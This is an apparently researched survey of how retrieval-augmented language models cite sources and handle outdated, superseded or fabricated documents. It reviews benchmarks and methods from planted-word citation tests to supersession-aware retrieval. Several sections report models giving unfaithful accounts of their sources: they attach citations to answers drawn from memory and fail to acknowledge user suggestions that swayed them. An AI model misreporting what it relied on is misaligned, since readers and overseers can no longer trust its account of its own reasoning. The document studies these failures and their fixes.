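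Wallat and colleagues expected almost no recoveries from the planted passages and many more from the original sources. The low figure for the original sources may mean that some of those citations were unfaithful too, or that the wording of the answers varies too much for this check. They did not report a run without documents, which would have shown how often the model could produce the statement from parametric knowledge.

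Another problem with reading these results as a rate of post-rationalization is that the citation to the Nixon passage is incorrect as well as unfaithful, which a reader who opened the passage could see. The test shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. This makes it plausible that some correct citations arise the same way, but the test does not measure how many. It also does not show where the answer came from. The model may have read "Carl Weathers" in document 1 and gone wrong only when it wrote the citation.

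### Agents trained to give correct answers

Developers train many search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known one and rewards a match. To find out whether this also makes citations more faithful, Khan and Bhuyan tested three open agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the base model serves as the comparison. The table shows how many percentage points more often each agent cited the planted passage than the base model did:

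| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

No agent cited measurably more faithfully than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's increase on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages from other questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

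The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. The base model's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID was 14 to 15 percent, so the study would probably have detected a drop by half but could easily have missed a drop by a quarter.

The result is unsurprising, since the rewards do not depend on the citations. It also applies only to a setting the agents were not trained for. They had learned to search over several rounds, but here they received five fixed passages and could not search. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model, so the two models' rates were measured on partly different questions.

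### Changing a fact in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether the answer came from the retrieved passages. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the model reports the false number, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, they classify the claim as parametric.

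After the edit, the passages for one question dated the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 29 June 1967, with citations. That answer is false but faithful to the documents. When asked about the Seljuk Empire, the same model still gave the original starting date of 1037 and cited two edited passages that gave 1866.

On ASQA's ambiguous factual questions, the parametric share was 1.2 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 13.3 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. It was 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, so size is not the only factor. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of parametric claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. All of these models date from 2024 and have successors.

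These rates depend on details of the method. Abbas and colleagues first edited only the body of each passage, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they corrected this and dropped questions that contained the number, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. The rate also depended on the size of the change. It was 4.6 percent when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the passage when the date was right. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test measures resistance to contradicting evidence, which is not quite the same as measuring where a claim came from.

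They also found that entailment models separated parametric claims from the rest no better than chance, which they attribute to the model choosing passages that agree with its answer. Their experiment does not fit that explanation. The edit had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited passage never contained the number in a parametric claim, and a careful reader could have caught the mismatch. The result mainly shows that entailment models can fail to detect a changed date. With unedited documents, though, even a flawless entailment model could not identify a parametric claim, because the cited passage does support it.

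Models usually used the passages even when they already knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. This makes individual unfaithful citations hard to detect. The best signal compared the model's probabilities for the number with and without the documents, and it mostly reflected what the model knew rather than what it used. At most 45 percent of the claims it flagged were parametric, so most warnings based on it would be wrong.

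### Removing one document at a time

Another way to test whether a document affected an answer is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. ContextCite removes sentences to produce citations, and the same method can test whether a model's stated sources are the ones it used.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, ran such a test on 200 contested yes-or-no questions, with about nine web passages each. Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model with newer successors, had to name the document whose removal would have the most impact. Naphade then removed each document in turn and found the one that changed the probability of "yes" the most:

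$$k = \arg\max_j \left| P(\text{yes} \mid q, D \setminus \{d_j\}) - P(\text{yes} \mid q, D) \right|$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D$ the full set of documents and $d_j$ the one removed. The model named the right document for 26 percent of the questions, while random guessing among nine would give about 11 percent.

That result may be less damning than it sounds, because the documents had little effect on this model. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.681 with no documents and 0.688 with all of them. When no document has much effect, several may be nearly tied for most influential, and the model gets no credit for naming the second most influential. Naphade also asked the model to predict the effect of removing a document, which is a different task from citing a source for a claim.

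*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gives a worked example of testing a model's citations by removing documents. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another 2024 model, was given ten passages and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the gold documents. Yet removing one of the cited documents had only a weak effect on the output, weaker than removing any of seven uncited ones.

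Faizan and Alharthi measure influence mostly by how many words of the answer change, so an answer that says the same thing in different words counts as influenced. They also set the threshold at the median for each question, so about half of the documents count as influential regardless of their actual effect. This is a single example, and they did not run removals for their full set of 7,405 questions because each question would have taken about eleven runs.

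If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may also change nothing, even if the model used both. This may be why removing single passages only weakly predicted which claims Abbas and colleagues had classified as parametric. On average over six models, the removal test ranked a parametric claim and a claim from the passages in the right order about 61 percent of the time. The editing test has flaws too, so the disagreement doesn't show which method is more accurate.

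The evidence on more recent models concerns users' suggestions rather than retrieved passages. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and had each model end by stating what it had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but in at most one of four runs when it was absent. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1 to 31 percent of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, acknowledged 55 percent but also credited 23 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

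Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned open models on statements corrected to match the removal test. For Qwen3-8B, this raised balanced accuracy on users' suggestions (the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential ones) from 0.49, about chance, to 0.86. Accuracy also improved for retrieved passages, which the training covered too. Models can learn to report what they relied on, but the training has to reward that directly.

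### Tracing the components that write citations

All of these tests infer what a model used from its outputs. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that Meta has since followed with newer ones. The model gets the same question twice, once with a document that answers it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. The prompt instructs the model to cite only a relevant document, so after answering "Kampala" it tends to open a citation bracket in the first run and end the sentence with a period in the second.

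They then copy internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, a technique called activation patching. If $\Delta$ is the model's preference for the bracket over the period, the effect of a component is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}}{\Delta_{\text{relevant}} - \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the copied values alone make the model as inclined to cite as it was with the relevant document.

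The first important step was matching names. The earliest layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries that mark to "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same text in both runs, but swapping the internal values at that word could restore or break the citation. Attention heads and other components in the middle layers add to the signal, and late layers convert it into a bracket. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60 percent of the preference for citing, but no component could produce a citation by itself.

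Strengthening the components that favor citing restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Weakening the components that citations depend on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. This is a large relative gain, but the share is still very low.

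van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. They suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow cues such as matching names. This would explain why four planted words can redirect a citation. However, they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot say how much the two processes overlap. They also studied one small model, mostly with a single short document, where the model had to decide whether to cite, not which of several documents to cite.

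### Does a reader need faithful citations?

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates sources that support an output from sources that contributed to it. A source that supports a sentence would support it equally well if another model had written it. A reader who finds the claim in a reliable document therefore has good evidence for it, even if the model wrote the claim from memory.

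A passage can support a claim even if the model did not use it to produce that claim. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that such a passage cannot confirm the claim, but an encyclopedia entry giving Berlin as the capital of Germany is evidence for that fact no matter what a model did with it. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, the reader may even have two partly independent sources that agree, whereas a model that only repeats the passage adds no evidence. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a model's answer corroborates a user's suggestion only if the model would have given that answer anyway. This is a reason to tell readers whether the model relied on the passage, but not to think less of a correct citation.

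The better argument for faithfulness is that a model that starts with an answer and then looks for a matching passage may pass over retrieved documents that contradict it. Its citation can still be correct, but most readers won't open the cited document, and those who open only that one won't see the others. Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from parametric knowledge should omit the citation or name "model memory" as its source. Omitting the citation would be honest about the claim's origin, but would withhold a document the reader could have used to check the claim.

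Faithfulness matters most when the documents change. If a new medical guideline lowers a recommended dose, a system that relies on the guideline will give the new dose, while one that relies on parametric knowledge may keep giving the old one, even if all its earlier citations were correct.

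## Tests with dated and outdated documents

A system that relies on its documents repeats any outdated information in them. Its citations can still be correct and faithful, because the outdated page supports the claim.

### One changed rule and four dates

German law lets a tenant object to a notice of termination on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024, Section 574b of the Civil Code required a written objection with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) turn this change into a test question in *Asking For An Old Friend*. A tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email ten days later. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a signed letter. Under the new rule, the objection is valid.

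Suppose a system retrieves a guide to tenancy law from 2023, answers that the objection is invalid because the Civil Code requires a signature, and cites the guide. The guide fully supports what the answer says about the Civil Code, and the model relied on it. Anyone who applies the "according to" test should accept the citation, but the answer is wrong. Four dates matter here:

| Date | In the example |
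|---|---|
| Publication of the document | 2023 |
| Period in which the rule applied | Until 31 December 2024 |
| Date of the question | February 2025 |
| End of the model's training data | Before November 2024 |

A document's publication date is a poor guide to the period for which its content is valid. Most of the 2023 guide may still be right, and an article from 2026 may describe the law of 2024. Questions normally concern the time when they are asked, but a lawyer may ask today about events in 2017, to which the law of 2017 applies. A model can know about the change without a document only if its training data extends past the change. The two models that Prior and colleagues tested on this kind of question, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (both since superseded), could not have known about it, because their training data ended before November 2024.

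### Why search returns the old version

Changing one number in a passage barely changes the vector that a retriever uses to rank it. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline, so ranking by similarity does not reliably put the new one first.

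When a new fact arrives, a developer might try to find and delete the stored fact it contradicts. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) tested whether similarity could identify such contradictions, using 98 pairs of sentences and one embedding model. The average cosine similarity was 0.812 for the 22 pairs in which the second sentence contradicted the first, and 0.800 for the 32 pairs in which it reworded or repeated the first.

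No similarity cutoff separates the two groups well. Yadav's best cutoff for recognizing duplicates was 0.98, but only 10 of the 15 pairs above it were duplicates. Yadav concludes that contradictions are more similar to the original than duplicates are, but the groups are too small for a difference of 0.012 to support that. The averages are about equal, which is enough to rule out a simple cutoff, at least for this embedding model. Yadav also develops a commercial memory system that uses a different method.

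A search can fail in the opposite way when the replacement document uses different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) describes an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The original report of the flaw closely matches the question and states that no fix exists. The note announcing the fix appeared two months later and mostly describes a new release. It ranks 420th among 2,300 documents, so a system that reads only the top five results will probably answer that the flaw is unpatched and cite the original report, which supports that answer.

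### Old and new versions side by side

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the *HoH* benchmark from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024. A program finds sentences that changed between two snapshots, and a small model discards edits that changed only the wording. For each remaining change, a larger model writes a question with a current and an outdated answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and its search engine covers both current and earlier versions of the articles.

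When the search engine did not use document dates, its top five results included a current document for 87.1 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88.4 percent. Lowering the scores of older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 49.5 percent, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2 percent.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested how models answer when the prompt contains both the current and outdated versions of a document. The prompt included the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to prioritize the most current information. The table compares two prompts, each with a current passage, a distractor, and a third passage that is either another distractor or the outdated version. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

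| Model | Correct, no outdated passage (%) | Wrong, no outdated passage (%) | Correct, one outdated passage (%) | Wrong, one outdated passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0 | 4.3 | 81.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4 | 4.9 | 66.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 19.9 |

All three models date from 2024 and have successors. For each model, one outdated passage more than tripled the share of wrong answers, although the prompt contained the dates needed to reject it. The models gave more wrong answers when the search found only an outdated version than when it found neither the outdated nor the current version, because they tended to abstain when it found neither.

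The order of the passages also affected the error rate, but the better order depended on the model. Llama-3.1-70B answered 8.9 percent of the questions wrongly when the newest passage came first and 19.5 percent when the oldest came first. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the oldest first, answering 11.7 percent wrongly, compared with 34.7 percent with the newest first. A developer who sorts documents by date would therefore have to test the order again after changing models.

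HoH's outdated documents are earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resemble the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues point out that outdated information on the web comes from many sources and is much more varied. The results may not apply when an old news report contradicts a new one and the two are worded differently.

### Questions about dated news

*A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoQA, which tests whether a system can find information about the right time. Its 5,176 questions cover Chinese news from January 2019 to August 2024. GPT-4o-mini reduced the articles to 294,696 short paragraphs of dated facts, and GPT-4o wrote questions from them. People then reviewed about 6,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues removed those with errors.

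Some ChronoQA questions name a date, such as the one asking who won the NBA Finals on 13 October 2020. The answers to others, such as "In July of last year, which Chinese player reached the Wimbledon mixed doubles final?", depend on when they are asked, so every question comes with a reference date. Another 1,915 questions need more than one document. To find out how the Nasdaq performed on the opening day of a youth forum, for example, a system must first find the forum's date.

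An ordinary search found 54.6 percent of the relevant passages in its top five results. Filtering by time lowered this to 49.0 percent overall, and from 26.9 to 15.5 percent for questions that need several documents. A plausible reason is that these questions often involve two dates. For a question about which of two events came first, a filter set to one date may remove the article about the other. Splitting the question into simpler ones worked better, finding 61.9 percent overall and 45.2 percent for questions that need several documents.

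Most answers in ChronoQA never go out of date. The winner of the 2020 Finals, for example, will not change. ChronoQA is therefore a weak test of whether a model would reject a superseded document.

### Regulations that replace one another

An amended regulation differs from an edited encyclopedia article because the old version remains correct for the period in which it applied. The amendment also states officially what it replaces and from what date. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) used such texts to build the benchmark TIDE, released in August 2026. It has 3,050 questions on 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025, many of which mix Bangla and English.

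A language model grouped provisions on the same subject, arranged them in a timeline and wrote questions from the timeline. Two experts checked the questions and answers and rated 94.9 percent as factually correct. Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models with no documents, with search results, and with the gold documents. The table shows how four of the models performed with search results. All four now have successors.

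| Task | GPT-5.2 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named document | 87.7 | 94.1 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Find the value in force on a given date | 66.7 | 62.0 | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Find the value in force "three years later" or similar | 32.4 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| Answer despite a passage stating the wrong version | 21.5 | 22.1 | 18.1 | 25.1 |

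In the last task, the prompt follows the retrieved clauses with a passage that confidently states the wrong version of a rule, as if a user had pasted in an outdated text. The best model answered 7.87 percent of these questions correctly with no documents, 25.09 percent with search results, and 27.62 percent with the gold documents. Since the gold documents improved so little on the search results, poor search cannot be the main problem.

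Under TIDE's strict scoring, an answer must have the right meaning and every expected date, so a model could reject the pasted text and still fail by giving the wrong effective date. The figure therefore does not mean that the pasted text misled the models three times out of four. The scoring alone probably does not explain the low results, because Kimi K2.5 got 60.6 percent under the same rule when it had to find the value in force on a given date. But the two tasks use different questions. The pasted-text task has only 116, which gives a sampling error of about eight percentage points either way, so the order of the leading models means little.

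Search limits the models on questions about a rule's whole history. When asked to put amendments in order, GPT-5.2 was right 66.2 percent of the time with the gold documents and 31.4 percent with search results. The search returned about ten clauses per question, which often left gaps in the timeline.

### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

TIDE and HoH do not separate errors caused by a document from errors the model would have made anyway. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, count only cases in which a model answers correctly without a document and then incorrectly after receiving an outdated one. They call this stale-document poisoning, though nobody has tampered with the documents:

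$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers that an outdated document made wrong}}{\text{answers that were correct without a document}}$$

The benchmark, released in September 2026, contains 317 reversals of official knowledge: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each reversal comes with a short outdated document and a matching current one, both based on official sources.

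The main experiment used the medical questions. The simplest prompt contained one outdated recommendation and its year. Another added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document only | 30% (16 of 53) | 37% (19 of 51) |
| Outdated document and instruction to follow it | 66% (35 of 53) | 75% (38 of 51) |

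The higher rates partly reflect the model following the instructions in the prompt. But developers who want grounded answers often give similar instructions, and the poisoned answers would score well on groundedness because the document supports them.

The models followed current documents just as readily. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current recommendation instead, six open models corrected 97 to 100 percent of the medical answers they had got wrong. A developer who makes models less likely to follow documents would therefore lose some of these corrections.

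With the instruction, poisoning rates for four open models from 2024 ranged from 17 percent (Llama-3.1-70B on software) to 91 percent (the same model on medicine), and larger models were not consistently more resistant. The newest model in the study was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. It answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly without documents, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

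Recognizing an old document did not reliably help. In a separate test, models sometimes labeled a recommendation as superseded or uncertain and followed it anyway. The labels were also unreliable. Llama labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

### The same document on two dates

The outdated and current documents in these tests recommend different things, so a model might prefer one because of its content rather than its date. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model had to choose between the old and the new answer, once for a date when the document still applied and once for a later date.

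With the tenancy rule, this would mean showing the model the 2023 guide twice. If the question is set in February 2024, the right answer is that the tenant needs to sign a letter. If it is set in February 2025, an email is enough. The score is the difference between how often the model chooses the old answer on the two dates:

$$G = P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{document still applies}) - P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{document superseded})$$

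The score is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for one that ignores the date, whether it always relies on the document or never does. Ahmed and colleagues also ran versions of the prompt that stated when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Date of question only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
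| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Nothing in the prompt for the first column indicates when the recommendation changed, so a model can switch at the right time only if it learned of the change in training. The low scores in that column therefore don't show that the models reason badly about dates. When the prompt states the end date, the task is little more than comparing two dates, which the two large models do almost perfectly. Consistent with this, Ahmed and colleagues used activation patching and found that the attention heads that respond to the date of the question also help the models compare ordinary numbers.

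Models often cannot work out from a publication date whether a document still applies, so it is better to give them the end date. Smaller models may need more help than that.

### Old law for old cases

Always choosing the newest text leads to the opposite error. In another question from Prior and colleagues, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful because the police then had to ask a judge unless waiting would have endangered the investigation. Since 24 August 2017, they have been able to order such samples themselves, so a system that cites the current code would wrongly answer that the order was lawful.

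The benchmark has 312 questions on six German statutes, which legal experts selected from 697 candidates written by Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments after November 2024, and the other 197 depend on a law that has since changed.

Prior and colleagues compared models with no documents, with web search, and with a date-filtered search. In the filtered search, a program reads the date of the events from the question and removes every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The search then ranks the remaining versions by similarity. The table shows the share of answers that reached the right legal outcome, according to an LLM judge whose scores agreed well with a legal expert's. For the older law, the table covers the 113 questions that depend on a single provision.

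| Model | Law that applies | No documents (%) | Web search (%) | Date-filtered search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 |

All five models have successors. Many questions have only two possible outcomes, so a model can be right by luck. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40 percent of the time but never received full marks for its reasoning. With the date-filtered search, it received full marks for reasoning on about half the questions. Some of the other scores are lower because models declined to answer, as instructed, when they lacked information. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions.

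The evidence that models prefer new law is weaker than the blood-sample case might suggest, and Prior and colleagues call their overall evidence for recency bias mixed. With web search, scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Without web search, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that web search favors newer texts, but old versions of a statute may also be harder to find online.

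Date-filtered search worked well here partly because a privately run database records when each version of a German federal statute was in force, and every question states the date of the events. If a user asks about a traffic stop "a few years ago", the filter has no date to use.

### Storing validity periods

Few collections come with such records, so several systems try to create them. *NUGGETINDEX* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) splits documents into single facts and stores each with a start date, an end date and links to its sources. If the text gives no start date, the system uses the document's date. When at least two sources report a newer value for something that can have only one, such as a company's chief executive, the system sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. A search covers only facts valid on the date of the question.

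The system was tested on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia that changed over time. GPT-4o-mini, an obsolete 2024 model, wrote the answers.

| Search method | Facts valid on the date of the question | Answers with facts from inconsistent times | Expected facts found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 84.0% | 16.1% | 49.7% |
| Passages within 180 days of the date | 92.1% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
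| NuggetIndex | 93.1% | 7.2% | 34.3% |

Filtering passages by publication date removed almost everything useful, because an old article can state a fact that still holds. NuggetIndex avoids such a large loss, but Zerhoudi and colleagues are wrong to write that it loses no recall. NuggetIndex found 34.3 percent of the expected facts, compared with 49.7 percent for ordinary search. When they turned off its filter for validity dates, it found 11.8 percentage points more, so some of the facts it excludes may be valid but misdated. The method also treats an edit to Wikipedia as a change in the world, so correcting a typo in a date could look like a new fact.

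Yadav's system, MemStrata, uses a simpler rule. It stores facts as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service, runs on port, 8000". If a later sentence gives the same subject and relation with a different value, the system marks the old fact as superseded and stops retrieving it. In four small tests with changing software facts, a 2024 model that had to answer gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time with ordinary RAG and 0 to 3 percent with MemStrata.

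These tests are easy for MemStrata and nearly impossible for ordinary RAG. The old and new sentences differ in only one value and have no dates, so the only clue to which is newer is the order in which they arrived. MemStrata uses that order, but ordinary RAG does not receive it. Yadav did not test the obvious alternative of storing a date with each sentence. On messier text, the share of changes that MemStrata could extract fell from about 97 to 44 percent.

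Rules like this can also discard facts that are still true. *TASK Memory* (November 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that checks whether a new memory replaces an old one. With Qwen3-8B, automatic replacement raised correct answers about revised facts from 33.3 to 79.3 percent and cut outdated answers from 53.3 to 8.7 percent. With Llama-3.1-8B, it eliminated outdated answers, but correct answers fell from 70.0 to 59.3 percent. When the system decided which memories to replace using only the address under which it files each one, it wrongly retired 47 percent of the memories in a collection about a single subject.

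Where official records show which document replaces which, a system can follow those links instead of guessing. Bacellar writes $d \leadsto d'$ when document $d'$ supersedes $d$. If $A$ is the set of documents that an ordinary search finds, the system first adds everything that supersedes them and then drops whatever has been superseded:

$$\text{cl}(A) = A \cup \{d' : d \leadsto d' \text{ for some } d \in A\}$$

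$$\text{front}(S) = \{d \in S : \text{no } d' \in S \text{ supersedes } d\}$$

The documents to use are $\text{front}(\text{cl}(A))$. For the lodash question, $A$ contains the report of the flaw, $\text{cl}$ adds the note about the fix, and $\text{front}$ then removes the report. The system searches for all documents about the same software package so that it finds the note despite its different wording.

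Bacellar counts a search as successful if it leads to the right answer and includes a replacement for every superseded document it returns. With the added step, the success rate rose from 27.0 to 97.5 percent on security notices, from 17.2 to 92.6 percent on overruled Supreme Court decisions, and from 6.4 to 77.4 percent on US drug records. In the drug cases that still failed, the question did not give the system enough information to identify the right records. With ordinary search, GPT-4o-mini wrongly said that a flaw was unpatched for 39 percent of the questions where a patch existed. The added step lowered this to 16 percent.

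Systems without such records can still use publication dates to rank documents. In a test by Ahmed and colleagues, a search ranked one current and two outdated documents by relevance and date. This lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

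## Tests with misleading documents

Outdated pages mislead because they were once correct. Other pages mislead for different reasons, and a rule that protects a model from one kind of misleading page can lead it to trust another. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tests models on several kinds of misleading pages. It introduces TREK, which combines a method for tracing wrong answers to their causes with two tests, one on live search and one on fixed documents.

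One of its examples concerns the Grammy for Album of the Year, which audio engineers can win as well as artists. Until February 2024, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea shared the record with four wins each. If someone asks in 2026 who has the most wins, a search could return five kinds of distractor. The examples below come from Hu and colleagues, except for the off-topic one.

| Type of distractor | What is wrong with it | Example |
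|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | It has nothing to do with the question | A recipe |
| Outdated | It was true at an earlier date | A page from before February 2024 says that Coyne and Ghenea are tied with four wins |
| Wrong scope | It answers a slightly different question | A 2026 page says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists |
| Old text with a new date | It repeats an outdated claim as if it were current | A page with a 2026 date says that Coyne and Ghenea are tied |
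| Fabricated | It was never true | A page with a 2026 date says that John Hanes holds the record with six wins |

A model that always relies on the newest page will reject the outdated one but may be misled by any of the last three. A model that checks whether a page answers the exact question will reject the one about Swift but not the fabricated one. If it then answers "John Hanes" and cites the fabricated page, the citation will pass any test of whether the cited page supports the answer.

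### Questions that bring up bad search results

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark that supplies almost half of TREK's questions. Six researchers spent eight months developing 254 questions for which a search engine returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. For a core set of 111, called Seal-0, they kept only questions that five models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-4.1 scores zero on Seal-0 because the researchers selected questions it had failed.

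The full set shows that search can hurt as well as help:

| Model | Correct without search (%) | Correct with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| o3-mini | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, but the models were not tested under the same conditions. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 used ChatGPT's built-in search, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini received Google results in their prompts. Pham and colleagues also tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so the questions may have been in its training data or search results. All four models now have successors.

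Each question has a label for what its search results contain. Results are "conflicting" if they mix correct and misleading answers, and "unhelpful" if none of them gives the correct answer. With search, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 22.2 percent of the questions with conflicting results and 18.2 percent of those with unhelpful ones. Without search, it scored about the same on both groups (15.3 and 14.5 percent). Conflicting results may be less of a problem because they include the correct answer.

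LongSeal, another version of the benchmark, supplies fixed documents instead of using search. The model receives one gold document at a random position among 12, 20 or 30 distractors. Pham and colleagues found that models often failed to pick out the gold document, but that its position mattered less than in older studies, where models tended to overlook documents in the middle.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

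SealQA scores only the final answer, so it cannot show whether an error came from a bad search or from relying on the wrong page. TREK separates these causes by checking the search results and then running the model again.

The search passes if every gold page is among the results. If not, an LLM judge extracts the decisive statement from the missing gold pages and looks for it in the pages the search returned. If the statement isn't there, the judge checks whether the model's queries were for the right person, date and fact.

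TREK then gives the same model the gold pages alone. If the model now answers correctly, TREK runs it once more with the gold pages and everything the original search found.

| What TREK finds | Cause |
|---|---|
| The evidence is missing, and the queries did not ask for it | Query |
| The evidence is missing, although the queries asked for it | Retrieval |
| The model fails on the gold pages alone | Misreading |
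| The model succeeds on the gold pages alone but fails once the other pages are back | Distraction |

Suppose a model answers "Taylor Swift" to the question about the Grammys, although its search found a page with the current record. It answers correctly when given only that page, but answers "Taylor Swift" again when given all the results. TREK would label this error "distraction". If the model were right both times, TREK would record that the original error did not recur.

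A wrong answer can result from errors in both search and reading. If the search missed the evidence, the last run includes gold pages that the model didn't see in its original attempt. In that case, "distraction" means that a better search alone would not have corrected the answer.

Two doctoral students checked the diagnoses for 94 wrong answers and agreed with them almost completely (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The students were reviewing the program's labels, which can raise agreement and may have done so when the TREC assessors saw GPT-4o's labels. Most disagreements were about retrieval. The program had reported evidence as missing even though another page in the results contained the same information, so it slightly overcounts retrieval failures.

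### Failures of the best models on live search

For the test on live search, Hu and colleagues collected 144 questions about facts that change quickly. They took 64 from SealQA, 49 from FreshQA and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, which are two other sets of questions for systems with web access. The table shows five of the 13 models:

| Model | Correct without search (%) | Correct with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
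| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
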